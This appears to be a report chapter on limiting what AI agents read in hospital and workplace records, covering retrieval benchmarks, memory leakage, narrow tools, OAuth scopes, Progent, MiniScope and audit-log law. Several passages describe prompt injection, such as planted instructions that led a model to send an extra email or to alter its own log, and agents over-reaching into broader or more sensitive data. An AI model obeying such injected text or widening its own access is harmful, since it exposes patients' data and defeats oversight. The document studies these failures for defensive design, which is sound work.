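A narrow search may exclude the record that has the answer. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 questions about real patients' de-identified records. One question asked when a patient's respiratory rate was first below 23 that day. The agent searched for 9279-1, the standard code for respiratory rate, but the hospital had stored its measurements under a local code, 220210. The agent found nothing and reported that there was no such measurement, although the record contained a rate of 21 at 2 a.m.

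The study also compared two ways of searching, with one search per question. The agent either wrote its own precise query or fetched every record of one type for the patient, such as all observations.

| Model | Needed records found, precise query | Needed records found, whole type | Correct answers, precise query | Correct answers, whole type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 43% | 58% | 25% | 22% |
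| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 59% | 32% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43% | 64% | 30% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 78% | 27% | 17% |

With every model, precise queries missed more of the needed records than fetching all records of a type, but led to more correct answers. Some of those answers may have been right by accident, because the correct answer to about 24% of the questions was that the record contained nothing relevant, and a query that is too narrow can also lead to that answer. For o4-mini, these questions account for the entire advantage of precise queries. On the remaining questions, its accuracy, calculated from the detailed results, was roughly 20% with precise queries and 21% when it fetched the whole type. Precise queries did especially badly on observations, which include laboratory results and vital signs: o4-mini found 9% of the needed records, compared with 41% when it fetched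 all observations.

Attempts to give a model an entire record, which averaged about 3 million tokens, also failed consistently. Extra records reduced accuracy even when they fit in the model's context. Among questions for which the agent had found everything it needed, it answered more accurately when it had retrieved less unneeded material. The myeloma study found something similar.

The best arrangement, which let the agent search several times and run code on the results, answered 50% of the questions correctly with o4-mini. Newer models would probably do much better, but even a very good model would still have to look up a hospital's local codes. The hospital could give the search tool a table that matches local codes to standard ones. The hospital could also let the agent list the names of the measurements in a chart before it reads any values.

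In principle, an agent needs to read very few records. In this benchmark, 80% of the questions required at most two of the roughly 9,000 records per patient.

*GapLeak* (2026) finds that agents lacking information they need turn to more sensitive sources if they can still access them. This is another reason to give an agent narrow credentials, but the agent also needs a legitimate way to request more data.

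### Widening the search in stages

Staged widening is one way to limit what an agent can search. The agent starts with a narrow search, and the software allows a wider one only if the first fails, and records the reason.

Suppose an agent's first search reads 5 records and is enough for 90% of tasks, and widening it reads another 500. The agent then reads an average of 5 + 0.1 × 500 = 55 records per task, instead of 500 if it always started with the wide search. In general, if the first search reads *a* records and succeeds with probability *p*, and widening reads *b* more, the average is *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

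Most of those 55 records come from the one task in ten in which the agent widens its search, so adding a middle stage lowers the average considerably. If reading another 50 records would settle 80% of the failures, the average falls to 5 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.02 × 500 = 20. The lower average doesn't help the patients whose tasks reach the last stage, because the agent reads 555 of their records.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices when the first search has failed. The search for the respiratory rate ran without an error and produced a clear but wrong answer. Software can catch some failures, but not all, by checking for warning signs such as no result for something that nurses measure every few hours, a latest result from before the patient's last visit, or two records that disagree. A hospital could find out how often the software misses a failure by running both the narrow and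 the wide search on a set of test charts.

When a search fails because of a technical error, the agent should try the same search again. In ToolPrivBench, agents often switched to a broader tool after one error, even though retrying would have worked.

For the respiratory rate, the next stage might be every code for that measurement, then all vital signs from that day, and only then the notes. These stages all involve the same patient and purpose, so the software could allow them automatically. A person should decide whether the agent may go further, for example by reading a psychiatric note for a billing appeal. AirGapAgent, by Bagdasarian and colleagues, includes an early form of this. If a doctor's office asks about something the minimizer left out, such as the patient's lifestyle, the assistant can ask the user for permission to share it. In an emergency, waiting for an answer could harm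 the patient, so a hospital might let the agent widen its search at once and review the case later.

The recorded reason should come from events that the software can observe, such as "no result under 9279-1 on December 31, widened to all vital signs for that day". If the agent writes the reason itself, it will probably often give a vague one, such as "needed more context".

### What an agent keeps for the next task

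Limiting what an agent can search achieves little if the agent remembers what it read in earlier tasks. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested how well models choose which remembered facts to include when they write to somebody on a user's behalf. They invented 10 users with an average of 147 remembered facts each about health, money, legal troubles and relationships. Each user had about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. The same fact could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another.

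Models sometimes included private details they should have left out. One message to a landlord mentioned the suspension of the user's nursing license, and one to an HR benefits office included a divorce case number.

The researchers count a fact as leaked if the model reveals it even once in a task where it doesn't belong. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it did each task five times, the figure rose to 25.1%, because it leaked different facts on different attempts. These figures are cumulative shares of facts, not shares of messages that contained a leak. They fairly reflect what happens to someone who uses the same assistant for years.

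Over the five attempts, GPT-4o leaked the fewest facts, at 14.8%, but passed on only 43.9% of the information its tasks required. Qwen-3 32B passed on 57.6% and leaked 69.1%. Stricter privacy instructions made GPT-5 leak less but also leave out more of the necessary facts. Leaks increased as the researchers added more facts that didn't belong in the task.

The benchmark measures disclosure, but its design also illustrates over-acquisition, because the model received all of a user's memories for every task. On average, about 7 of them were necessary and 84 were clearly inappropriate to share, with the rest unclear or disputed. Some commercial assistants handle memory similarly.

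The users were fictional, the agents had no tools, and the researchers used GPT-5 itself to judge which facts were appropriate, though they kept only the clear cases. Newer models may choose better, but companies often train a model further for their own use. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that even harmless training of this kind can make a model worse at choosing which memories to share.

It would be better not to give the model irrelevant memories at all. In *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues study ways of dividing memories by subject. That could keep a medical history out of a letter to a landlord, but a model can still share too much about the right subject. In messages to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 leaked 14.3% of the financial details it should have withheld from that office.

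The AEPD suggests dividing memory by case, which is stricter. The software would not open the store for Eva's leave case when her manager asks who should lead a project. Each entry could also have an expiry date, so that it disappears when the case ends.

Labels can protect text that an agent writes using its memories. In *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep working across many requests, text that a model derives from restricted data inherits the restrictions of all its sources. A remark such as "often absent in winter" would therefore keep the label of the sick notes it was based on. *Flowsh* (2026) stores the labels with the files, so they persist into the next session. Lahjouji and Colaco compared the main ways of controlling agents' use of data and found that only information-flow control covered both facts pieced together from several sources and inferences built up over several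 sessions.

The agent can often save a reference to the potassium result instead of a copy, and fetch the value again when a later task requires it. The database then checks the permission and purpose again, and the agent gets the corrected value if the laboratory has changed it. The reference needs a neutral name, because a name like "psychiatric note, May 3" reveals sensitive information.

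## Giving agents tools that return only what a task needs

Search filters limit which records an agent can find, but not how much of a record a tool returns. A hospital could restrict an agent to one patient's laboratory results and still give it a tool that returns every result since 2019 when the agent needs only today's potassium level.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool it picked, which arguments it passes, how much data the tool returns, and how much of its access it hands to another agent. Common agent software covers only the first by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of frameworks for building agents, found that they control which tools an agent can see but don't check whether each call is authorized. With such a framework,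 an agent that has a laboratory tool could use it on any patient whose chart the tool can open.

### A tool that returns one potassium value

Suppose the hospital's first tool, `get_patient_record`, takes a patient number and returns the chart. However careful the model is, it can't find a potassium value this way without reading everything else. A narrower tool, `get_latest_lab`, could work like this:

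| Part of the tool | Design |
|---|---|
| Input from the model | The name of a test, from a fixed list |
| Input from the software | The patient, taken from the chart the clinician has open |
| Output | Value, unit, time of the sample, the laboratory's comment on the sample, and whether the result is final |
| Reasons to refuse | No chart is open, the task doesn't cover this test, or two records match the patient |
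| Warning | The number of newer documents that the search didn't cover |

The software, not the model, selects the patient's chart, so the model doesn't need the patient's name and can't confuse two people with the same surname. Text planted in a note also can't direct the tool to another chart. The tool can also include the hospital's local codes, which the agent in the respiratory-rate example lacked.

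The warning covers cases like the May result in a scanned letter. The tool would still return the March value, but it would also report that one newer document fell outside the search. The agent can then request a wider search or tell the doctor that the value may be out of date. The warning should leave out the document's title, which could reveal a diagnosis.

A tool that refuses a request should return the reason. An agent that receives only "error" can't tell a refusal from an outage, so it may try a broader tool when it should stop or retry.

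### What narrow tools cost

A separate tool for every test would be unworkable. If a hospital offers 1,000 tests and each tool's description takes 100 tokens, the descriptions take up 100,000 tokens before the agent has read any data. A single tool that takes the test as an argument avoids this, and the hospital can still restrict which tests a task may request. Even so, the number of tools grows quickly. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) examined ten widely used services, such as Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and counted between 32 and 247 operations in each.

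Narrow tools also can't answer questions nobody foresaw. If a doctor asks why a patient is always tired, an agent with only `get_latest_lab` can check hemoglobin and thyroid values, but it will miss a note about insomnia. It might also request 60 tests one after another, returning more data than a sensible broad search would.

So most hospitals will also need a broader tool. As with staged searches, the software can leave it off the agent's list of tools until the narrow ones have failed.

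### A scope for one patient's laboratory results

A narrow tool achieves little if the agent can bypass it, for example by writing its own query with the same credentials. Hospital systems can restrict those credentials with SMART on FHIR, which applies the OAuth standard to health records. OAuth lets people give a program access to an account without sharing their password. The program receives an access token whose scopes determine what it may do.

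The first version of SMART could limit a program only by type of record. Version 2 can add search conditions, according to HL7's *SMART App Launch*. This scope allows access to one patient's laboratory results:

`patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`

`patient/` limits the token to a single patient. `Observation` is the record type that includes laboratory results and vital signs. `r` and `s` allow reading and searching, and without `c`, `u` or `d` the program can't create, update or delete anything. The part after the question mark limits access to laboratory results, which excludes vital signs and other observations. (The full string also contains the address of the code list that defines "laboratory".) Replacing `patient/` with `system/` would extend the scope to whatever the software itself is authorized to access, which may be every patient in the hospital.

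Even the `patient/` version covers every laboratory result, including HIV tests and drug screens. HL7's *SMART on FHIR Obligations and Capabilities* doesn't require US systems to support scopes narrower than such categories, although a hospital may offer them. For documents, HL7 recommends a category scope but doesn't require it. That scope covers all clinical notes, so it can't give access to surgical notes without also giving access to psychiatric ones.

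SMART Permission Tickets' *Constraint*, an unofficial draft, would let the person authorizing access limit it to a single code, such as the one for potassium. The server grants only what falls within both the ticket's scopes and the program's request, and local policy can reduce that further. But these scopes describe kinds of records, so a limit such as "only the newest result" still has to be built into the tool.

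Rich authorization requests, an OAuth extension from 2023, are more flexible. A program describes the access it wants in separate fields, such as the type of data, the permitted actions and the particular record. A hospital could define a request that means "read the newest potassium result for this patient". The hospital would have to specify the fields and program its server to enforce them, and an agent built for one hospital's definitions might not work at another.

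### Permissions that outlast their use

A hospital can issue a new token for each task and let it expire after a few minutes. This limits the damage if someone steals the token, but an agent can read thousands of records in that time, so the token also needs a narrow scope.

When an agent gains and loses permissions also affects how many unneeded ones it holds. Suppose an agent looks up potassium, then kidney function, and then messages the doctor, and each step requires a different permission. If it gets all three at the start, it holds two unneeded permissions at each step, for a total of six across the three steps. If it gets each permission when needed and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If it gets each permission when needed and loses it after that step, the total is zero.

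In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted unneeded permissions this way in 12 simulated workflows. The average was 117 for an agent with every permission in its area, 26 with everything granted at the start, 13 with permissions added as needed, and zero with expiry after each step. They also tested a small model on an email task, with a planted instruction to send a second message after the legitimate one. The model sent the second message in all nine runs in which it still had permission to send, and in none of the three in which that permission had expired. These tests were very small, and expiry worked perfectly because the researchers had listed in advance what each step needed.

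The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, favors the second pattern. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), dated July 28, says that a program should request only the scopes it needs and, if it later needs more, should request the new ones together with all the earlier ones. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) connects this to long tasks in which an agent discovers that it needs more access. Requesting the earlier scopes again saves interruptions, but an agent that needed clinical notes once may keep access to them for the rest of the job.

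The rules are stricter about tokens. A server must accept only tokens issued for it, so a token for the calendar can't be used to open the chart. But authorization is optional in MCP, and if a server doesn't indicate which scopes a request needs, the program asks for all the scopes the server advertises. That list is supposed to be minimal, but whether it is depends on whoever wrote it.

### Why a shared service account defeats the limits

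An MCP server is not allowed to pass the user's token on to the record system behind it, so it needs other credentials there. A single service account for all staff is the easiest to set up, but it needs every permission that any of them needs, so a billing clerk's question runs with a surgeon's access. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. Limiting the agent's scopes on the server doesn't help if the server then uses an account that can open every record.

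A shared account also makes it harder to tell who was responsible. The record system logs only that the account opened a chart, and 300 employees may use that account. The credentials should instead identify both the agent and the person it is working for, and be valid for one task.

Standards for this are still developing. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of software and AI agents. The agency asked for comments on how to apply existing standards such as OAuth, but did not set requirements.

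### Progent: rules for each call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check every tool call with ordinary software before it runs. A policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. For the potassium question, one rule would be enough:

`allow get_latest_lab when test in [potassium, creatinine]`

The tool can return creatinine results because a careful agent checks kidney function before recommending potassium. If the agent requests an HIV test result, the tool refuses the request and returns the reason, and the agent can continue with the task.

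Writing such a policy for every request would take too long, so a language model drafts each one from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, then compares the old and new policies. If the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked, it takes effect at once; otherwise, it needs approval. An attacker who manipulates the model therefore can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed.

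Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In both tests, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

These results are about harmful actions. In the AgentDojo test, the researchers allowed non-sensitive read-only tools throughout, so the 1.0% doesn't measure how much unneeded data the agents read. A hospital could also write rules for reading, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's firm guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people easily make mistakes when they write them by hand.

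### MiniScope: the smallest permissions for a plan

MiniScope doesn't require anyone to write a policy. The agent first submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then looks up which OAuth scopes permit each call and selects the lowest-scoring combination that covers the plan. By default, a scope's score is the number of operations it allows.

Suppose an agent plans to read a laboratory result and a blood pressure. A laboratory scope allows 5 operations, a vital-signs scope 4, a scope for all observations 12, and one for the whole chart 60. MiniScope selects the first two because together they allow 9 operations, fewer than either broader scope. In general, it minimizes the sum of cost(*v*) × *x*(*v*) over all scopes *v*, while ensuring that at least one granted scope covers each call. Here cost(*v*) is the number of operations scope *v* allows, and *x*(*v*) is 1 if the scope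 is granted and 0 otherwise.

The user can then refuse the selected scopes or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and blocks calls outside the granted scopes. It added 1% to 6% to the running time.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the method to the ready-made connections that ChatGPT and Claude offered to other services in 2025 and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection advertised read-only functions but requested permissions for 50 operations, including changing and deleting emails, when 32 would have been enough.

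MiniScope is less useful against over-reading. A scope for reading Gmail covers the whole mailbox, and MiniScope doesn't restrict which messages the agent opens within it. It also finds the least permission the agent's plan needs, and the plan may be broader than the task. If the agent plans to search all notes for a potassium value, MiniScope will correctly determine that the plan requires access to the notes. The user then has to notice that the plan is excessive.

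### ToolMinimize: removing data from outgoing calls

An agent may also put too much personal data into its tool calls. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, August 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist's office. The agent sends the weather service the name and full address of a cancer center, when "New York, NY" would have been enough. In the paper's tests of three older models on 20 everyday requests, 81% to 88% of calls contained unneeded sensitive data. When the models had explicit privacy instructions, 36% to 76% of calls still did.

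ToolMinimize rewrites the call before the agent sends it. It looks for sensitive data, checks which fields the receiving tool needs, and then removes, generalizes, replaces or shortens the rest. To measure the effect, Li and Xu multiply three numbers for each item: sensitivity, from 1 to 4; exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's device to 1 for an outside service without a contract; and 1 if the tool doesn't need the item or 0 if it does. For the cancer center, the name scores 4 and the street address and postal code score 3 each, so the original call scores 10 and the rewritten call scores 0.

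Across 307 calls by three models, this score fell by 81.2% to 92.0%. Every rewritten call was still valid, meaning it had the right format and the fields marked as necessary, but a valid call can still be useless. In a test of 20 tasks on simulated services, only 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four were map searches in which ToolMinimize had removed the address the user wanted to find. The reduction also includes only data that the software detected, and its basic version found just 43.5% of direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers. An optional component raised this to 73.9%.

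ToolMinimize limits only what an agent sends. If an agent has loaded two years of a chart and asks an outside drug database whether a diuretic lowers potassium, ToolMinimize can remove the patient's name and psychiatric diagnosis from the question, but both remain in the agent's context. It is a useful addition to `get_latest_lab`, which keeps the diagnosis out of the context.

### Who decides what the task needs

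All of these tools depend on someone judging what the task needs, whether by putting potassium and creatinine on the list or by deciding that a plan to read all the notes is excessive. The software can reliably enforce that decision even when it is wrong.

| Who decides | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule for each type of task | Repeated work, such as billing appeals | Somebody has to foresee the task |
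| The user | Unusual requests with a clear purpose | People approve without reading |
| A second model | Varied requests in ordinary language | It makes mistakes, and attackers can mislead it |

Fixed rules are the easiest to defend because a privacy officer can review them before any agent uses them, and the same request always gets the same answer. But somebody has to classify the tasks first, as the researchers did in the experiment on identifiers.

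User approval is more flexible but soon becomes tiresome. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, Zhu and colleagues found that MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. HL7 warns that people often choose "select all" when an app offers it. The user may also have little reason to refuse, because the records usually belong to somebody else. For example, a billing clerk saves time by clicking "allow", but the patient bears the risk.

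Approval works better if people can see what they are choosing between. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* describes an agent that has to edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel. It can do this with a permission that allows 6 operations or with one that allows 265. Both count as minimal because neither includes everything the other allows. The paper recommends showing such alternatives to whoever approves the access. A screen that displays only "Allow access to Teams?" doesn't show the approver that there are two options or how much each one allows.

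A second model can handle requests that no rule anticipated. When Zhu and colleagues had models choose the permissions for a plan, leading commercial models from 2025 found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models only 20% to 34%. In an easier version of the problem in *Incomparable Minima*, six newer models chose from a list of sufficient permissions. They picked a minimal one in 99.0% of cases, but the one with the fewest operations in only 74.1%. Deciding which records a vague question requires is harder than either test, because the operations in both were already known.

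The best arrangement probably combines fixed limits with a model that can narrow access but not widen it. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a fixed ceiling for each role, a classifier that selects permissions for the current task, and a ban on certain combinations of permissions. For example, a hospital might never let an agent read charts and email outsiders in the same task. If the classifier makes a mistake, the agent gets too little or too much access, but never more than the ceiling allows. A person would decide only the exceptions. Progent's tests suggest that these can be rare, since only 6% of policy updates widened the agent's permissions.

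The ceiling helps less when the task is vague. If a doctor asks for help with an afternoon's clinic, the ceiling might be the full charts of 15 patients, unless the doctor first chooses a narrower task for each patient, such as "check recent laboratory results".

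## Recording each query an agent makes

When a task is too vague to limit in advance, as with an afternoon's clinic of 15 patients, a hospital can still record what its agent opened. A query-level log has an entry for each search or tool call, showing who made it, when, for which task, and what it returned. Most legal rules on access logs predate AI agents and were written for staff opening files, so they require less detail than an agent's log needs.

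### What HIPAA requires

Section 164.312(b) of HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals and their business associates to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic health information. HHS's *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* explains that an audit trail covers the activity of application processes as well as users, so an agent's searches belong in it. Section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) requires these organizations to review the records regularly.

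Neither provision lists what an entry must contain. The current eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires a hospital choosing security measures to consider its size and capabilities, its technical infrastructure, the cost, and the probability and seriousness of the risks. For a large hospital whose agent reads thousands of charts, these factors favor a detailed log, because the risk is greater than with one clerk and software can write the entries cheaply.

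HHS proposed extensive amendments to the HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025, but they are not yet law. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the federal government's 2026 agenda of planned rules lists them as a "long-term action" and moves the projected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that such dates are only projections.

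HIPAA gives patients little access to these logs. Patients can ask for an accounting of disclosures, but it covers only information that left the organization and omits disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations (Maryland Health Care Commission, 2012). A Duke patient who asked for an accounting would probably learn nothing about Scout.

HHS tried to change this in May 2011 by proposing an "access report" that would name anyone who had opened a patient's electronic record, including hospital staff, and give the date and time, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *HIPAA Privacy Rule Accounting Disclosures Under HITECH Act Comments*. The report would not have given the reason for each access, as Chiropractic Economics' *HHS publishes proposed revisions to accounting of disclosures requirements* (2011) pointed out.

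HHS assumed hospitals already had the necessary logs, because the Security Rule required them to record activity. AMIA, the American association for medical informatics, disputed the assumptions behind the report. Bloomberg Law's *The HIPAA Accounting NPRM and the Future of Health Care Privacy* argued that HHS had misread the Security Rule, misunderstood how hospital systems work and underestimated the burden. These objections seem to have prevailed. In May 2018 the government announced in its agenda that HHS would withdraw the proposal and ask for new ideas, according to Mondaq's *A New HIPAA Accounting Rule on the Horizon*.

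The burden was a problem, and agents would also make the report less useful. A patient might receive 40 lines naming the same software, with no explanation of what it was looking for.

### A hospital that could not show who had read a file

The European Court of Human Rights (2008), in *Case of I v. Finland*, considered the consequences of a missing log. The applicant was a nurse with HIV who worked in one clinic of a public hospital and was a patient in another. Early in 1992, when hospital staff could freely open the patient register, she began to suspect that her colleagues knew her diagnosis.

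She complained to the authorities in 1996. The hospital's system showed only the five most recent consultations of a file and deleted those once the file went back to the archive. It identified the working unit but not the person, so nobody could determine who had read her file. The Finnish courts rejected her claim for damages because she couldn't prove unlawful access, and ordered her to pay the other side's costs.

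The European court found a violation of her right to respect for private life. It said the Finnish courts had overlooked the hospital's poor record-keeping when they required her to prove her case. Stricter limits on access, or a log of everyone who had opened the file, would have put her in a better position. The court awarded her €8,000 for non-financial harm, plus legal costs.

An agent would quickly make that hospital's system useless. Its fifth call would remove the last remaining entry for anyone who had read the record earlier, and logging a shared service account would hide who was responsible, just as logging only the working unit's name did.

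But a log alone would not have satisfied the court, which required "practical and effective protection" against unauthorized access in the first place. The Finnish government had objected that a hospital can't verify every request in advance because staff often need records urgently. That objection was fair for people in the early 1990s, but it is weaker for an agent because software can check each of the agent's calls against a policy before running it.

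### The right to know when and why

Under the GDPR, people can use logs to check how an organization has handled their data. In *Case C-579/21* (*Pankki S*), the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) ruled on a request by a man who had been both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank. He had learned that colleagues had looked up his customer data several times in late 2013, and in 2018 he asked who had done so, when and why.

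The bank explained that he advised a customer whose debtor shared his surname, and that it had investigated a possible conflict of interest. It refused to name the employees. The Court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations. He could learn the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and the employees' own rights also had to be considered.

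If Eva asked about her sick notes, her employer would therefore have to tell her when the agent had opened them and for what purpose. The employer could hardly withhold the agent's name on privacy grounds, but the manager who asked about her leave has the same protection as the bank's employees.

The Court observed that logs show the "frequency and intensity" of consultations, so people can check whether the stated purpose explains them. It also treated the bank's logs as records of processing that a regulator can demand.

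Every employee who had consulted the data told the bank's auditors why. An agent's software has to record the purpose of a query when the agent makes it, because a model questioned months later may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its search.

The European Union's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space will give patients the right to see which provider or person opened their data through the official access services for health professionals, when, and what they opened. This information must remain available for at least three years. The right applies to patient summaries and prescriptions from March 26, 2029, and to laboratory results from March 26, 2031.

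The regulation also requires record systems to log the provider, the individuals, the categories of data, the time and the data's origin. They don't have to log the query or the purpose. A system may make one entry for a "group of events", so 40 reads by an agent could be logged as a single entry.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these logs must help people identify risks, follow the system after its release and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't expressly require an entry for each record the system reads.

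An agent that looks up Eva's leave balance would probably not count as high-risk, but one that helps choose a project leader might, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes allocating tasks based on personal traits.

These duties do not apply yet. Under an amendment the European Union adopted in 2026, they take effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Organizations that use a high-risk system will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

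### What an agent's log needs

An ordinary access log might record that a cardiologist opened a chart at 9:14. Anyone with doubts can ask the cardiologist why. An agent may make dozens of choices in that time, and nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards, so its log needs more detail.

The record of each query should contain the human request in its original words, because a later summary may make the task sound broader than it was. It should identify the agent and the person the agent is working for. It should also include the versions of the agent's model and instructions, since an update to either can change what the agent reads.

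The log should record each query's parameters, because an entry like "searched the notes" could describe a search for potassium or a search for depression. It should also list which records and fields came back and identify the version of each record, in case somebody corrects the chart later.

The log should record where the stated purpose of each query came from. An entry of "treatment" is better evidence of the purpose when the software takes it from an appointment than when the agent fills it in. The log should also include the decision on each call, including blocked calls, and the rule behind it. If the search widened, the log should show what triggered this and who or what approved it.

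Here is a log for the potassium question, in the version where the newest result is in a scanned letter from May. It starts with one entry for the whole task:

| Task entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Task and time | T-4817, June 3, 9:14 |
| Request | "What was this patient's latest potassium value?" |
| Person | Clinician C-208, cardiology |
| Agent | Chart agent 3.2, model version 7, instructions version 12 |
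| Patient | P-20931, from the open chart |
| Purpose | Treatment, from today's appointment |
| Starting scope | Newest potassium result |

The entries for the individual calls all carry the task number:

| Time | Query | Decision | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:14:02 | `get_latest_lab(test=potassium)` | Allowed, rule 4 | Result L-881, version 1: value, unit, time, comment, status. Warning: one newer document not searched |
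| 9:14:03 | `search_notes(text=potassium)` | Blocked, rule 4: notes out of scope | Nothing |
| 9:14:04 | `list_documents(newer_than=L-881)` | Allowed, rule 9: scope widened automatically after the warning | Document D-552: type and date |
| 9:14:05 | `read_document(id=D-552)` | Allowed, rule 9 | D-552, version 1: full text, two pages |

The last line shows that the agent received two full pages to find one number, perhaps because the hospital had no tool to extract a single result from a scan. The potassium value isn't in the log, since anyone entitled to see it can follow the reference to the chart.

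### Fitting the log into FHIR

Hospitals can record most of this in AuditEvent, FHIR's existing record type for logs. In AuditEvent, "agent" means any participant in an event, so the cardiologist and the software would both be agents.

The table compares the sample log with Release 4B of the standard:

| In the sample log | AuditEvent element | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the entry | `recorded` | Required |
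| Clinician and AI agent | `agent`, once for each | Only one participant required |
| System that reports the call | `source` | Required |
| Query and parameters | `entity.query` | Optional |
| Record returned | `entity.what` | Optional |
| Purpose | `purposeOfEvent` or `agent.purposeOfUse` | Optional |
| Allowed or blocked | `outcome` | Optional |
| Rule applied | `agent.policy` | Optional |
| Fields returned | None specifically, though `entity.detail` can hold them | Missing |
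| Original request | None | Missing |
| Widening and its trigger | None | Missing |

An AuditEvent can therefore be valid if it records only that the chart agent ran some kind of query at 9:14 and which system reported it. It can omit the patient, the search terms, the reason and the cardiologist. HL7 also allows an entity to have "either a name or a query", so the search and the records it returned need separate entities.

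A hospital or a country can make optional elements mandatory with a profile, a set of additional rules for the format. The Uzbekistan Digital Health Platform has its own profile for AuditEvent. Its example entry for a practitioner's search for a diagnosis includes the patient, the time, the outcome and a reference to the record returned. The potassium lookup would be recorded the same way, with the AI agent as a second participant.

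An organization can record the missing items in FHIR extensions, which are extra fields it defines itself. Another hospital's software may not be able to process them, so a shared extension for AI agents would be more useful than a separate one for each vendor. Release 5 also lets an entry refer to a task, which would help connect the four calls to the cardiologist's question.

### One question, dozens of entries

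Scout's users ran 80,465 tasks in about eleven months. If each task took 30 calls, a log of every call would have about 2.4 million entries. A log that size is easy to store but too long for people to review line by line, and HIPAA requires hospitals to examine activity as well as record it.

Grouping entries by task makes the log manageable. A patient could see one line, such as "June 3, cardiology, through the chart agent, to find the latest potassium value: one laboratory result and one letter". A privacy officer could open that line to see the individual calls. The hospital should keep the record of those calls after writing the summary, because only that record shows the blocked search and that the letter was two pages long.

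Even a detailed log doesn't establish that the task required each read. The next section considers what an auditor can conclude from one.

### Records that a search ranks but doesn't return

It is not always obvious which records a search has accessed. Suppose an agent searches a patient's 400 notes for "potassium". The search software scores all 400 and returns 20 titles with short excerpts, and the agent opens two of the notes.

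A sensible log would describe the 400 notes by the filter, such as "all notes for P-20931 since June 2024", and give the total. It would list the 20 notes individually as "title and excerpt" and the two that the agent opened as "full text". Listing all 400 as read would exaggerate what the agent learned and make the two opened notes hard to find. A log of only those two would omit 20 titles and excerpts, one of which might be from a psychiatric note.

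If the software removes forbidden notes after the search, the log should also include how many it removed. A sudden drop to zero could mean that the filter has failed.

The log should also include searches that return no results, because an agent that searches for a patient's HIV tests and finds none has still learned something about the patient.

### The log as a store of sensitive data

Data minimization also applies to the query log, because search terms can reveal as much as a medical chart. The entry "Searched P-20931 for HIV" suggests a diagnosis or at least a suspicion of one, and the original request may contain a name or a symptom. *Pankki S* shows that logs also contain personal data about staff.

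A log entry can usually list record references and field names without copying the returned text. Some designers might store a hash of the text, a short code computed from it, to prove later what the agent received. This offers almost no protection for a potassium value. There are only 90 values from 1.0 to 9.9 in steps of 0.1, so anyone who knows the method can compute all 90 codes and find the match. Using a secret key to compute the hash prevents this, but storing a reference to the right version of the record is simpler.

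Few people should be able to read the search terms. The hospital could let the help desk see the time and result of a call, and reserve the terms and the original request for privacy staff. The log should also record each time someone consults it.

Deciding how long to keep the log is harder. The AI Act's minimum is six months, and the European Health Data Space requires three years. Neither would have been long enough for the Finnish nurse, who complained more than four years after she became suspicious, or the bank's former employee, who asked more than four years after the lookups. But keeping every search term for five years creates a large store of sensitive data. A reasonable compromise is to delete the exact terms after a year or two, unless there is a complaint, and to keep the time, the people, the purpose and the record references for longer.

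### Why the log belongs at the data source

The easiest place to log an agent's calls is the agent's own software, which already has the request and the plan. But a fault in that software can affect both the search and the log. For example, Copilot's audit records sometimes omitted files whose contents Copilot had used. An agent that can write to its own log could also alter it, by mistake or because of an instruction planted in a document.

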